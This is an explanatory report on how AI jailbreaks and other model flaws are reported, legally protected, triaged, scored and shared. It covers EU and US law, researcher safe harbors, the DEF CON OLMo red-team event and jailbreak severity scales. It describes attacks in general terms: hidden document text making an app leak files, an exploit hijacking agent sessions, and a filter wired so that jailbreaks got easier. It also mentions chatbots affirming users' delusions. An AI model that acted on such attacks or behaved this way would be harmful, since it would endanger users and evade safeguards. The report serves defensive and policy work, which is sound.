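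Fast repairs can also conflict with preserving evidence. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider investigating the cause must not alter the system in a way that could affect later work on that cause. Freshfields lists replacing the components involved and changing log files among the risky steps. A developer that normally blocks a jailbreak within hours would need to save the old version and notify the authorities first.

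The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gave August 2026 as the starting date. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) doesn't cover serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Article 55 separately requires the developers of these models to track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

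The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under Commitment 9 of its safety chapter, developers provide the staff and procedures to track serious incidents, report them without undue delay and take corrective action, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The commitment applies throughout a model's life. An outside report could alert a developer to an incident, but the commitment wouldn't cover a jailbreak that hasn't caused serious harm.

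Article 89 gives companies that build on a general-purpose model a right to complain about its developer. A complaint must allege a breach of the Act, and a jailbreak isn't necessarily a breach. The startup could complain that OpenAI had failed to meet a legal duty, but not simply that its model had given a bad answer.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring companies to report flaws upstream. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. The manufacturer must also fix the vulnerability and, if it develops a modification to do so, share the relevant code or documentation with the component's maker, according to Cyberday's *Vulnerabilities in third party components*.

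The duty is straightforward for ordinary software. A company that finds a fault in the copy of libcurl inside its app must tell the curl team and share its fix. Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act*, which summarises a Commission FAQ, explains that the duty applies even if nobody can exploit the fault in the finished product. This is useful because the same fault may be dangerous in another product.

Manufacturers must also make it easier for others to report vulnerabilities in their products and in third-party components, including by providing a contact address (*Facilitating Sharing of Potential Software Vulnerability Info* quotes the requirement). This requirement goes further than the state laws' contact mechanism because the address is specifically for vulnerability reports and comes with a duty to repair.

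Article 13(6) takes effect on December 11, 2027, the date that Applus+ Laboratories' *Cyber Resilience Act Reporting Obligations* uses to separate older products from new ones. The duty to notify the authorities started earlier, on September 11, 2026. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours for vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and for severe incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

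It isn't clear how Article 13(6) applies to AI models. If a company includes an open-weight model in a writing app that runs on the user's own computer, the model looks like a component. Suppose a tester showed that hidden text in a document makes the app leak the user's files. If the company traced the vulnerability to the model, it would have to protect its own users and tell the model's developer.

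Many products instead send requests to a model running on the developer's servers. The article covers a component "integrated in the product", and a hosted model might not count as one because the app's maker never receives a copy. The argument for counting it is that the app may be useless without the model, and its users face the same danger wherever the model runs. If regulators decide that hosted models don't count, the strongest upstream duty won't cover a very common way of using AI.

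Even when a model clearly counts, the duty applies only if the manufacturer identifies the vulnerability as the model's. A prompt injection might work because the model follows instructions in hidden text, because the app gave the model too much access, or for both reasons. A company that limits that access may decide that the fault was its own and never tell the model's developer. The duty also covers only vulnerabilities, so an app maker probably wouldn't have to pass on a complaint about dangerous medical advice.

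### Cost, over-reporting and missed jailbreaks

Companies worry about having to satisfy several similar laws at once. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws consistent enough to amount to a de facto national standard. The three laws define an incident almost identically, so most of the extra work in reporting comes from different deadlines and recipients. California and New York can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule.

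The argument that a legal duty would be too burdensome is weak against the state laws as written, because their reporting duties cover only developers of very large models and reportable incidents should be rare. It is stronger against a law that would require every AI company to answer every flaw report, since a popular chatbot could attract far more junk reports than curl did.

Taylor Wessing (2025) says that one of businesses' biggest concerns in the EU was that they might have to report a single event under several laws. DLA Piper also notes broad industry criticism of the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which leaves many terms undefined or unclear. A company with little time and an unclear definition has a good reason to report anything that might qualify. Both the AI Act and the state laws let companies send an initial report and add to it later, which makes the deadlines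 easier to meet but could also produce many reports with little detail.

Reporting duties could also make companies less eager to look for problems. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that under the Cyber Resilience Act, the time limit for reporting begins when the manufacturer learns of a reportable problem, which can happen through a customer complaint or news story. Manufacturers don't have to search all their old products. A company could therefore test less and make its reporting channel hard to find to avoid deadlines. Requiring a contact address makes this harder, which is a good reason to combine incident reporting with a duty to accept outside reports.

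Raising the reporting threshold reduces over-reporting but leaves more flaws outside the law. The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for covering only certain catastrophic risks above a high level of harm. Under SB 53, a developer would not have had to report the "Inception" jailbreak, the exploit that took over ChatGPT Agent sessions, or a universal biological jailbreak that a tester found before anyone misused it, because none of these would, on its own, have counted as a critical safety incident.

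When a developer reports an incident, other companies may learn little from it. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. This protects details that could help attackers, but another developer whose model has the same flaw can't rely on the state to warn it.

New York could go further without passing another law. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the state's new office may consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happens after a critical safety incident. Such rules could help the public learn whether a developer fixed the problem, though they wouldn't necessarily cover jailbreaks that cause no incident.

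A general duty to fix jailbreaks would be hard to write, because a strict legal deadline could encourage the same narrow repairs that bad publicity does. A more realistic law would require a developer to acknowledge a serious report, test it, and tell the reporter what it changed or why it changed nothing. California already requires large developers to send similar updates to their own safety staff, so extending the requirement to outside reporters wouldn't take a new procedure. The main difficulty would be deciding which outside reports are serious enough to deserve an answer.

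## Do account bans and legal threats deter testing?

A duty to answer flaw reports does little good if people are afraid to test the model. Someone who tries to jailbreak a commercial model usually breaks its terms of service, and can lose the account they need for the work. Testers may also worry that the developer will sue them or that a prosecutor will treat the test as hacking. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that these fears discourage people from looking for flaws and from publishing what they find. They asked developers for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend testers who follow published rules.

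### Terms of service and suspensions

A developer's usage policy lists what people may not do with a model, and breaking it also breaks the terms of service. These policies generally forbid requests for harmful output, whatever the user's motive. In early 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and Inflection all prohibited much of the research that had exposed jailbreaks, according to Longpre and colleagues. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) call this an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

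Limits on automated use can apply to testers too. A jailbreak that works only some of the time may need hundreds of runs, which few people would type by hand. Under Anthropic's Responsible Disclosure Policy, last updated in February 2025, security testers must not disrupt its systems with tools that generate substantial traffic. A few hundred sessions would hardly strain a large developer's systems, but the policy doesn't specify how much traffic counts as substantial.

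The most immediate penalty is account suspension, which a company can impose without going to court. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check how many cases there were or what the testers had done.

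The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its co-authors. He had helped show that Midjourney has a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost a tester hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult if the company has also blocked the tester's credit card and email address.

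Midjourney then added a warning to its terms that it would collect money from users who cost it money by knowingly infringing someone's intellectual property. Longpre and colleagues read this as a threat against research like Southen's. But the sentence they quote is about infringement, and a researcher could reasonably argue that it doesn't apply to testing.

### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, allows lawsuits and criminal charges against people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. A jailbreaker normally has a valid account and types into the ordinary chat window, so a claim that they lacked authorization would rest mainly on violations of the terms of service.

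A user who gets a model to answer a forbidden question hasn't entered a part of the computer that was closed to them. A developer could argue otherwise, on the grounds that its safeguards are a technical barrier and a jailbreak gets past them much as a stolen password gets past a login page. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the legal analysis is complicated. The law would apply far more clearly to someone who took over another user's session with an AI agent.

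In May 2022, the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. To qualify, researchers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Looking for flaws to extort a company doesn't qualify. According to Legal News (2022), prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before bringing any CFAA charges. If the section recommends against charges, they must inform the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead, and in some cases need approval.

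The policy also rules out most cases based solely on "exceeding contractual authorization", according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022). This may help jailbreakers more than the rule on good-faith research, because it doesn't require them to show that they were looking for a security flaw, which someone testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not be doing. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, also says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the department's language doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

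The Justice Department's policy on charging people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) doesn't stop a developer from suing. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* notes that the policy has no effect on civil liability. The department can also change it without Congress, as it did when it replaced the 2014 version.

### Copyright law and the 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) generally prohibits getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as by breaking the encryption on an e-book. Violators can face lawsuits, and willful violations for commercial advantage or private financial gain can be crimes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access* (2024) explains that the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three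 years.

In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI, such as tests for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry coalition, supported them. It argued that the lack of clear protection was likely to discourage research, and cited as evidence the many people who had signed an open letter endorsing the safe harbor paper. The signatures show that many people were worried, but not that any of them had dropped a test.

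The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian rejected it that October. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Office head Shira Perlmutter concluded that the problems researchers described came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address them. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* gives another reason: too little evidence that section 1201 had significantly deterred testing.

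The Copyright Office denied a proposed exemption for AI security research in 2024, but its reasoning was favorable to testers. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson of the Office said the research was "not within the scope of 1201". If that is right, testers don't need an exemption. The Hacking Policy Council had asked the Office to confirm this and welcomed the result, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*.

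The Office's view also fits how a jailbreak works, because the tester already has access to the model and the refused answer doesn't exist until the model generates it. A court could still disagree, and a developer might have a stronger argument against someone who extracted copyrighted training data or broke into a paid service. For an ordinary jailbreak test, section 1201 looks like a much smaller risk than losing an account.

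### What a safe harbor would promise

A company that has agreed not to sue researchers can still close their accounts, so Longpre and colleagues drafted two promises. In one, the legal safe harbor, the developer agrees not to threaten or bring legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy. It treats their work as authorized under the CFAA, makes no DMCA claim against them for bypassing protections, and waives any terms of service that would prohibit the research. If someone else sues the researchers, the developer takes steps to make it known that their work was done in good faith.

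In return, researchers report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep sensitive details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues think it most important that the company not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. If a dispute reached court, the researcher would have to justify their actions.

The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. The developer makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize good-faith research, and agrees not to restrict a project on the grounds that it might hurt the company. It reviews research proposals through an independent process, hears appeals from suspended researchers and restores accounts it shouldn't have suspended.

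Universities or nonprofits could decide who gets this protection. Each would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to those keys. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who want Meta's social media data. A developer that wanted to keep control could approve researchers itself, but would have to publish its criteria and allow appeals.

The paper's appendix describes how registration and appeals could work together:

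1. Before testing, the researcher registers their name, institution, access key, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test.
2. If the developer's monitoring flags the account, staff look for a registration. If there isn't one, they can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, they check that the institution is recognised, the prompts match the plan and the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
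4. If the developer still has concerns, it can suspend the account and explain why to the researcher's institution or supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who decides within a set time such as 30 days.

Longpre and colleagues compared this with what seven companies offered in early 2024. "Partly" under safe harbor means that the company protected some research but either excluded much of the model testing that Longpre and colleagues wanted protected or left the scope unclear.

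| Company | Researcher access program | Legal safe harbor | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for enforcement | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Google | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Inflection | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
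| Midjourney | No | No | No | No | Partly |

OpenAI had expanded its safe harbor that January to cover research on model safety, after seeing a draft of the paper. But a year later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Piao and colleagues found safe harbor clauses in 67% of AI-specific disclosure policies and 18% of other policies.

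### Two clauses compared

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard safe harbor that its customers can adopt. The table compares it with Anthropic's own Responsible Disclosure Policy.

| | HackerOne's clause | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Good-faith researchers who report to the company while its program is active | People who follow the policy, except those under US sanctions or living in sanctioned countries |
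| Which systems | AI systems the company owns or controls | Anthropic's internet-facing systems, applications and websites |
| Which flaws | Potential flaws, vulnerabilities and unintended outcomes | Technical vulnerabilities, but not adversarial testing of models or problems with their responses |
| Who judges good faith | Not stated | Anthropic alone |
| Legal action by the company | None, including for bypassing technical protections | None over the research or its responsible disclosure |
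| Reporting the tester to others | The company won't | Anthropic keeps the tester's name and contact details private unless the tester consents or the law requires disclosure |
| Terms of service | Limited exemption | Not mentioned |
| Lawsuits by others | On request, the company takes steps to make known that the research was in good faith | Not mentioned |
| Demands for payment | Withholding findings until paid may count as bad faith | Disclosure must be unconditional |
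| Other limits | No unnecessary damage, theft of sensitive data or copying the system to build a competitor | No more exploitation than needed to prove the flaw, and no keeping of data |
| Publication | Not mentioned | Only after written notice from Anthropic |
| Account suspension | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The row on flaws matters most to a jailbreaker. HackerOne's clause would cover a good-faith test of whether a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, while Anthropic's policy excludes it. In the same policy, Anthropic welcomes emailed reports of jailbreaks with enough detail to replicate them, but the policy doesn't protect the testing needed to find them. The rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 for its paid security bounty have the same gap, and still let the company decide whether a tester acted in good faith.

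OpenAI goes further and promises safe harbor for "model issues research" that follows the rules of its security bounty. Testers must use only their own accounts, unless OpenAI authorizes otherwise, and keep vulnerability details confidential until the company releases them.

HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide to its clauses, recommends that companies and researchers agree on what counts as good faith, and adds that a company can't withdraw protection retroactively. These rules would be stronger if they were in the clause itself. New programs on the platform get HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research by default, but have to opt in to the AI one. Adopting the AI safe harbor doesn't change a program's scope, so a company could protect people who test for jailbreaks and still refuse their reports.

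Neither text mentions account suspension, the penalty with the most evidence. A suspended tester could point to HackerOne's exemption from the terms of service, but the clause doesn't provide an appeal or a deadline for restoring the account.

### How much testing do these risks prevent?

The suspensions show that the risk is real, but not how many people it deters from testing. Longpre and coauthors base their claim about deterrence on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. They report that many researchers wait for someone else to go first, and that some share their findings only with close contacts or choose milder attacks over dangerous ones. Longpre's talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* adds that people may fear hurting their chances of a job at the companies they test.

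These accounts are plausible and come from people who do this work. But the same people were campaigning for a safe harbor, and they don't report how many researchers had changed their plans. They also acknowledge that the discussions left out anyone who had decided against safety research, so they may have missed the people who were most deterred.

The choice of models also suggests that researchers may have been avoiding suspension. Most of the research that Longpre and colleagues knew of involved OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax, or Meta's Llama, which people can download and test without risking an account ban. Researchers also had other reasons to choose these models, since a downloaded model is easier to study closely and ChatGPT had an enormous number of users.

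Many people test models despite the risk of bans and legal threats. The paper lists about twenty studies of jailbreaks and related weaknesses, hobbyists trade jailbreaks on social media, and Pliny the Liberator announces his publicly. The risk probably matters more to a doctoral student whose other projects depend on the same account than to a hobbyist. Researchers face obstacles besides fear, and the FLARE-AI team found that many didn't know where to report a flaw.

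There is less evidence on lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues don't give an example of a developer suing someone over a good-faith jailbreak test. Their closest example is The New York Times's copyright case, in which OpenAI argued that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to get its evidence. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit, so the case is weak evidence of how it would treat a researcher who sent it a private report. The argument could still worry a researcher whose findings might end up in court.

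Better evidence that legal threats deter research comes from social media researchers. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 Ars Technica article in which more than 100 of them said they had stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. But they studied a single platform with an unusually combative owner, and the fear may be weaker among people who test AI models.

OpenAI's change in January 2024 offers a way to test the claim. If fear of legal action had been deterring many people, outside reports about its models should have increased afterwards relative to reports about rivals' models. The paper came out about five weeks after the change, which was too soon to tell whether they had.

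### Misusers who claim to be researchers

Developers have good reason to be careful about exemptions for safety testing. A safety tester and someone who wants to make a nerve agent may send the same prompts, and both can claim to be doing research. If that claim were enough to prevent a suspension, people misusing the model would make it too.

Longpre and colleagues propose basing protection from lawsuits on what a person did. Someone who sold a jailbreak, or never reported it, would lose the protection. This works well for lawsuits because they come after the event, when there is evidence to examine. It works less well for account bans because the developer has to act while the model may still be giving harmful answers. If those answers include instructions for making a pathogen, a review a month later can't take them back.

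Registration helps with this, since the developer knows about the project before the first alarming prompt arrives. But it favours people backed by a recognised institution. An independent artist like Southen or a programmer at a small company that builds on the model might not qualify. A university that is held responsible for misuse could also turn down the riskiest projects, which may be the most valuable ones. Longpre and colleagues worry that developers might accept only a few partners or exclude their critics.

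A sensible compromise would depend on how much harm the testing could do. The developer could immediately suspend an account whose prompts concern biological weapons, and have an outsider review the case within days. If a tester is checking for bias or bad medical advice, the account could stay open during the review, because a few more bad answers would do little harm. Longpre and colleagues leave the question open and call for more empirical research on the drawbacks and benefits.

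### What a developer can't promise

A company can give up its own right to sue, but not anyone else's. HackerOne's clause states that it does not bind third parties. If a test gets a model to reproduce a copyrighted photograph, the photographer can still complain, even if the developer has promised not to sue.

Prosecutors also decide for themselves whether to bring charges. A developer's statement that it authorized the research would make a CFAA case harder to bring, because the offence depends on a lack of authorization. The statement wouldn't help in places where knowingly getting a model to generate certain images can be a crime even during a safety test. Longpre and colleagues suggest that governments protect responsible testing of this kind through legislation or a public policy on prosecution. Their proposals are written for US law, so a tester elsewhere may face different risks.

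The booking company in the earlier example could adopt HackerOne's clause and invite people to test its travel assistant, but the assistant is built on Model A, and the company couldn't speak for Model A's developer. The developer's monitoring might flag a tester's prompts, which could get the company's own access to the model suspended. A deployer that wants outside testing would therefore be wise to get the developer's agreement first.

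Testers may also face a new risk when a deployer forwards their report to the developer. Under the safe harbor for its security bounty, GitHub shares the details of a report with an affected third party only after that party commits not to take legal action against the researcher, and it passes on the researcher's identity only with written permission. A deployer could use the same wording for model flaws, so that the developer gets the report without the tester having to trust a company they have never dealt with.

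## Can reports of every kind be sorted and shared?

Legal protection might bring in more reports, but somebody has to read them. A two-day event at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas in August 2024 gives some idea of the work. There, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. They used Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw, which covers unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope.

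*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' perspective. The organisers had deliberately made the model's documentation too ambitious by claiming that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that a separate filter model, WildGuard, stopped harmful ones. A panel from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it and whether it contradicted the documentation.

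Participants filed 200 reports, and the panel paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. McGregor and colleagues don't say how many reports the panel accepted, but the total paid limits how many could have earned the top rate of $500. One participant also received a $1,000 bonus. If the bonus came out of the same $7,400, the panel could have paid the top rate for at most 12 reports, or 6% of those filed.

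### Why one failure is rarely enough

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review because the flaw seemed insignificant. The most common problem was that a report gave one more example of a known kind of failure, such as a single prompt that got past the filter.

In ordinary security work, a single success can be enough to prove a flaw. If a tester gets into a stranger's account even once, the system has allowed something it was supposed to make impossible. A claim about a model's general behaviour is about how often something happens, so a single failure proves little, just as one missed email proves little about a spam filter.

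Suppose a developer claims that its filter misses 2% of harmful prompts. Someone who tries 100 harmful prompts has an 87% chance of finding at least one miss even if the claim is true. But if they choose 50 prompts in advance and the filter misses five, the claim is probably wrong, because a true rate of 2% would produce five or more misses only about 0.3% of the time.

The DEF CON organisers logged every prompt and answer so that participants couldn't present hand-picked samples and hide the attempts that had failed. Judges who spot-checked the logs found several reports whose arguments didn't match the data.

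A developer shouldn't insist on a sample when a single answer could do great harm, such as a working method for making a pathogen.

### What the judges struggled with

Many participants came from security and were used to submitting a single working attack. McGregor and colleagues describe one security engineer who kept submitting individual jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 bounty for evidence of a systematic failure.

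People then began mass-producing jailbreaks for $50 each, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying for single-prompt jailbreaks. The engineer was annoyed again, but after several conversations with the judges he produced two systematic demonstrations worth $500 each. He also won the $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. In total he earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid.

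McGregor and colleagues think one participant would have given up without the small payments. This is only one case, but it shows why a program might want to pay something for a first attempt, and why it should cap those payments. Supporting participants also took a lot of staff time. Volunteers helped them improve their reports, and the judges effectively ran a help desk. A company that receives reports from strangers online would find it hard to offer the same support.

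The judges also had trouble working out which part of the system had failed. While processing reports, they discovered that the event's organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo in a more permissive way than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer, which made jailbreaks easier. Many reports therefore described a fault in the connection between the two models, which participants could not see. The same confusion could easily arise in a commercial product if one company supplies the model and another adds the filter.

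Other decisions depended on knowledge or values. The panel had to decide whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and whether a depiction of a religious figure was harmful when some cultures forbid it and others celebrate it. The panel had legal experts on hand, and the participants' similar backgrounds kept the range of subjects fairly narrow, but a popular chatbot would attract complaints about medicine, law and politics in dozens of countries.

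McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer unable to judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use. This would reduce the number of difficult reports, but people might keep using the model that way. The DEF CON panel did something similar after a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. The panel changed the documentation to say that the model wasn't meant for legal advice. That warning would help a company building a legal product on OLMo, but it didn't change the model's answers.

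### Reports written by AI

The DEF CON participants attended in person. Programs that take reports online also have to deal with people who ask an AI system to find a fault and submit whatever it writes. The curl project received seven reports in 16 hours during one week in January 2026, according to It's FOSS (2026). That is a heavy load for a small team, because a false report can look as serious as a real one until someone checks the code.

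The team tried several remedies before it stopped paying bounties, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. It added a question asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people answered honestly, and then the others learned to say no. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming them helped a little, but not enough.

The curl project took a risk when it stopped paying for vulnerability reports. In ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, Stenberg, curl's founder, said he could only hope that people would still report real vulnerabilities. He also didn't want to exclude AI entirely. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post by Michael Tsai, relays Stenberg's estimate that more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports had led to corrections in curl. By spring 2026, he complained less about junk reports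 than about the chaos of handling good ones.

A rule against AI-written reports would therefore exclude useful findings along with worthless ones. It makes more sense to ask for evidence that is hard to fake and easy to check. The curl team can run a proof of concept and see whether the program crashes. For a model flaw, the equivalent is a set of prompts the developer can rerun and the number of times the model failed.

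AI might also help with the checking, but there is little evidence for this. Software can easily run a submitted prompt 50 times, but judging the 50 answers is harder. At DEF CON, a set of automated scores that didn't rely on human judgment proved more confusing than useful. Participants also had no proper way to label the answers themselves, and McGregor and colleagues consider a labeling tool the most valuable feature to add. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so automated judges might do better now, but a developer would still need to compare their decisions with those of human experts before letting the automated judges close reports.

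McGregor and colleagues would also filter people by their reporting record, as Bugcrowd does for its commercial clients. This should work better than curl's bans, because a reputation is harder to replace than an account. But it favours professional bounty hunters. A programmer who happens to find a serious flaw while building a product may never have filed a report before, so the filter could give that report low priority.

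### Scoring severity

Software teams usually decide what to fix first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The score depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the vulnerability and how much it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. If it damages none of them, the base score is zero. A flaw that leads a chatbot to give dangerous mental-health advice would score zero. On a strict reading, so would a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon. CVSS also has no way to record a success rate, such as the 28% in the travel assistant example.

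A good scale would be useful because people can disagree widely about how serious a jailbreak is. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that an alleged jailbreak, limited to hacking, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. When the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a jailbreak severity scale it had worked on with partners in Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program.

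The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, has since proposed a very similar scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as a rough counterpart to CVSS. Version 1.0 covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and rates each one from zero to three in four ways:

| Score | What a zero means | What a three means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model is about as capable in a cyberattack as one without safeguards |
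| Capability scope | It works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without being redesigned |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. This is sensible because a jailbreak that helps someone do what a cheap criminal service already does is a small problem. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

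A jailbreak is rated by how much it adds to existing tools, which include other companies' models. If a rival's model with weak safeguards will already do the same work, a jailbreak of a well-protected model adds little and gets a low rating. One developer's failure to fix a flaw could then make the same flaw seem less urgent everywhere else. The baseline also changes as models improve, so a rating of zero in 2026 won't mean the same as a zero in 2028.

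Mozilla's 0DIN uses a different formula. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates a score out of ten as

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

where V is the share of tested companies whose models are vulnerable, M is the share of tested models, R is the share of forbidden subjects for which the jailbreak works, and F measures how fully the answers deliver the forbidden content. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and its answers average 80% for content. It scores 6.95.

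A jailbreak that works on only one of those ten models, but produces perfect answers on all three subjects, scores almost the same, at 6.65. The formula gives up to four of its ten points for working across models and companies, whereas none of the Forum's four scores measures how many companies are affected. But 0DIN's formula has no term for how dangerous a subject is. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) lists copyright violations and biological threats among the subjects 0DIN now tests, and few people would consider equally complete answers about the two equally serious.

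Both scales are for jailbreaks, so neither would help a developer decide whether to work first on a hiring tool that is biased against women or a chatbot that agrees with users' delusions. A program that accepts reports of every kind of flaw would probably need separate queues with separate scales, and someone to decide how to divide the staff between them.

### CERT/CC as a go-between

Once a developer has confirmed a flaw, other companies may need to know about it. CERT/CC treats this as an extension of its work on ordinary software. It first listed problems in coordinating disclosure for internet-connected devices, and later concluded that many of them were common to other new networked systems, including AI. Carnegie Mellon University also has a response team for AI security, AISIRT, which takes reports through CERT/CC's existing form. Lauren McIlvenny of CERT told Carnegie Mellon University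 that AI researchers should learn the security field's methods and adapt them where necessary.

In the "Inception" case, CERT/CC could make sure that seven companies received a warning, which a lone researcher might have struggled to do. But it could not make them explain their fixes or share their findings with each other, and only DeepSeek provided a statement.

A coordinator also has to hear about the flaw first. FLARE-AI's link with CERT/CC might help, but a developer that receives a report directly usually has no duty to pass it on.

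### Sharing among rivals

The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel for sharing such reports. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Before the members had a formal arrangement, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All the Forum's members signed that agreement in March 2025.

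The agreement is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

- *Vulnerabilities* include jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways around a model's safeguards.
- *Threats* include details of who may be trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

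Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, they can test their own models against a jailbreak or create training examples to fix the weakness it reveals. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the legal and technical arrangements also protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law.

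Little is public about the results. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* confirmed that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer. In May, the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It hasn't named any specific fixes, or published how many jailbreaks members shared or how many still work.

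The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret. But it could, without helping attackers, publish how many it circulated in a year and how many of those still worked on each member's models after 90 days. The Forum's members fund it, and its claims will be hard to check until it publishes figures like these.

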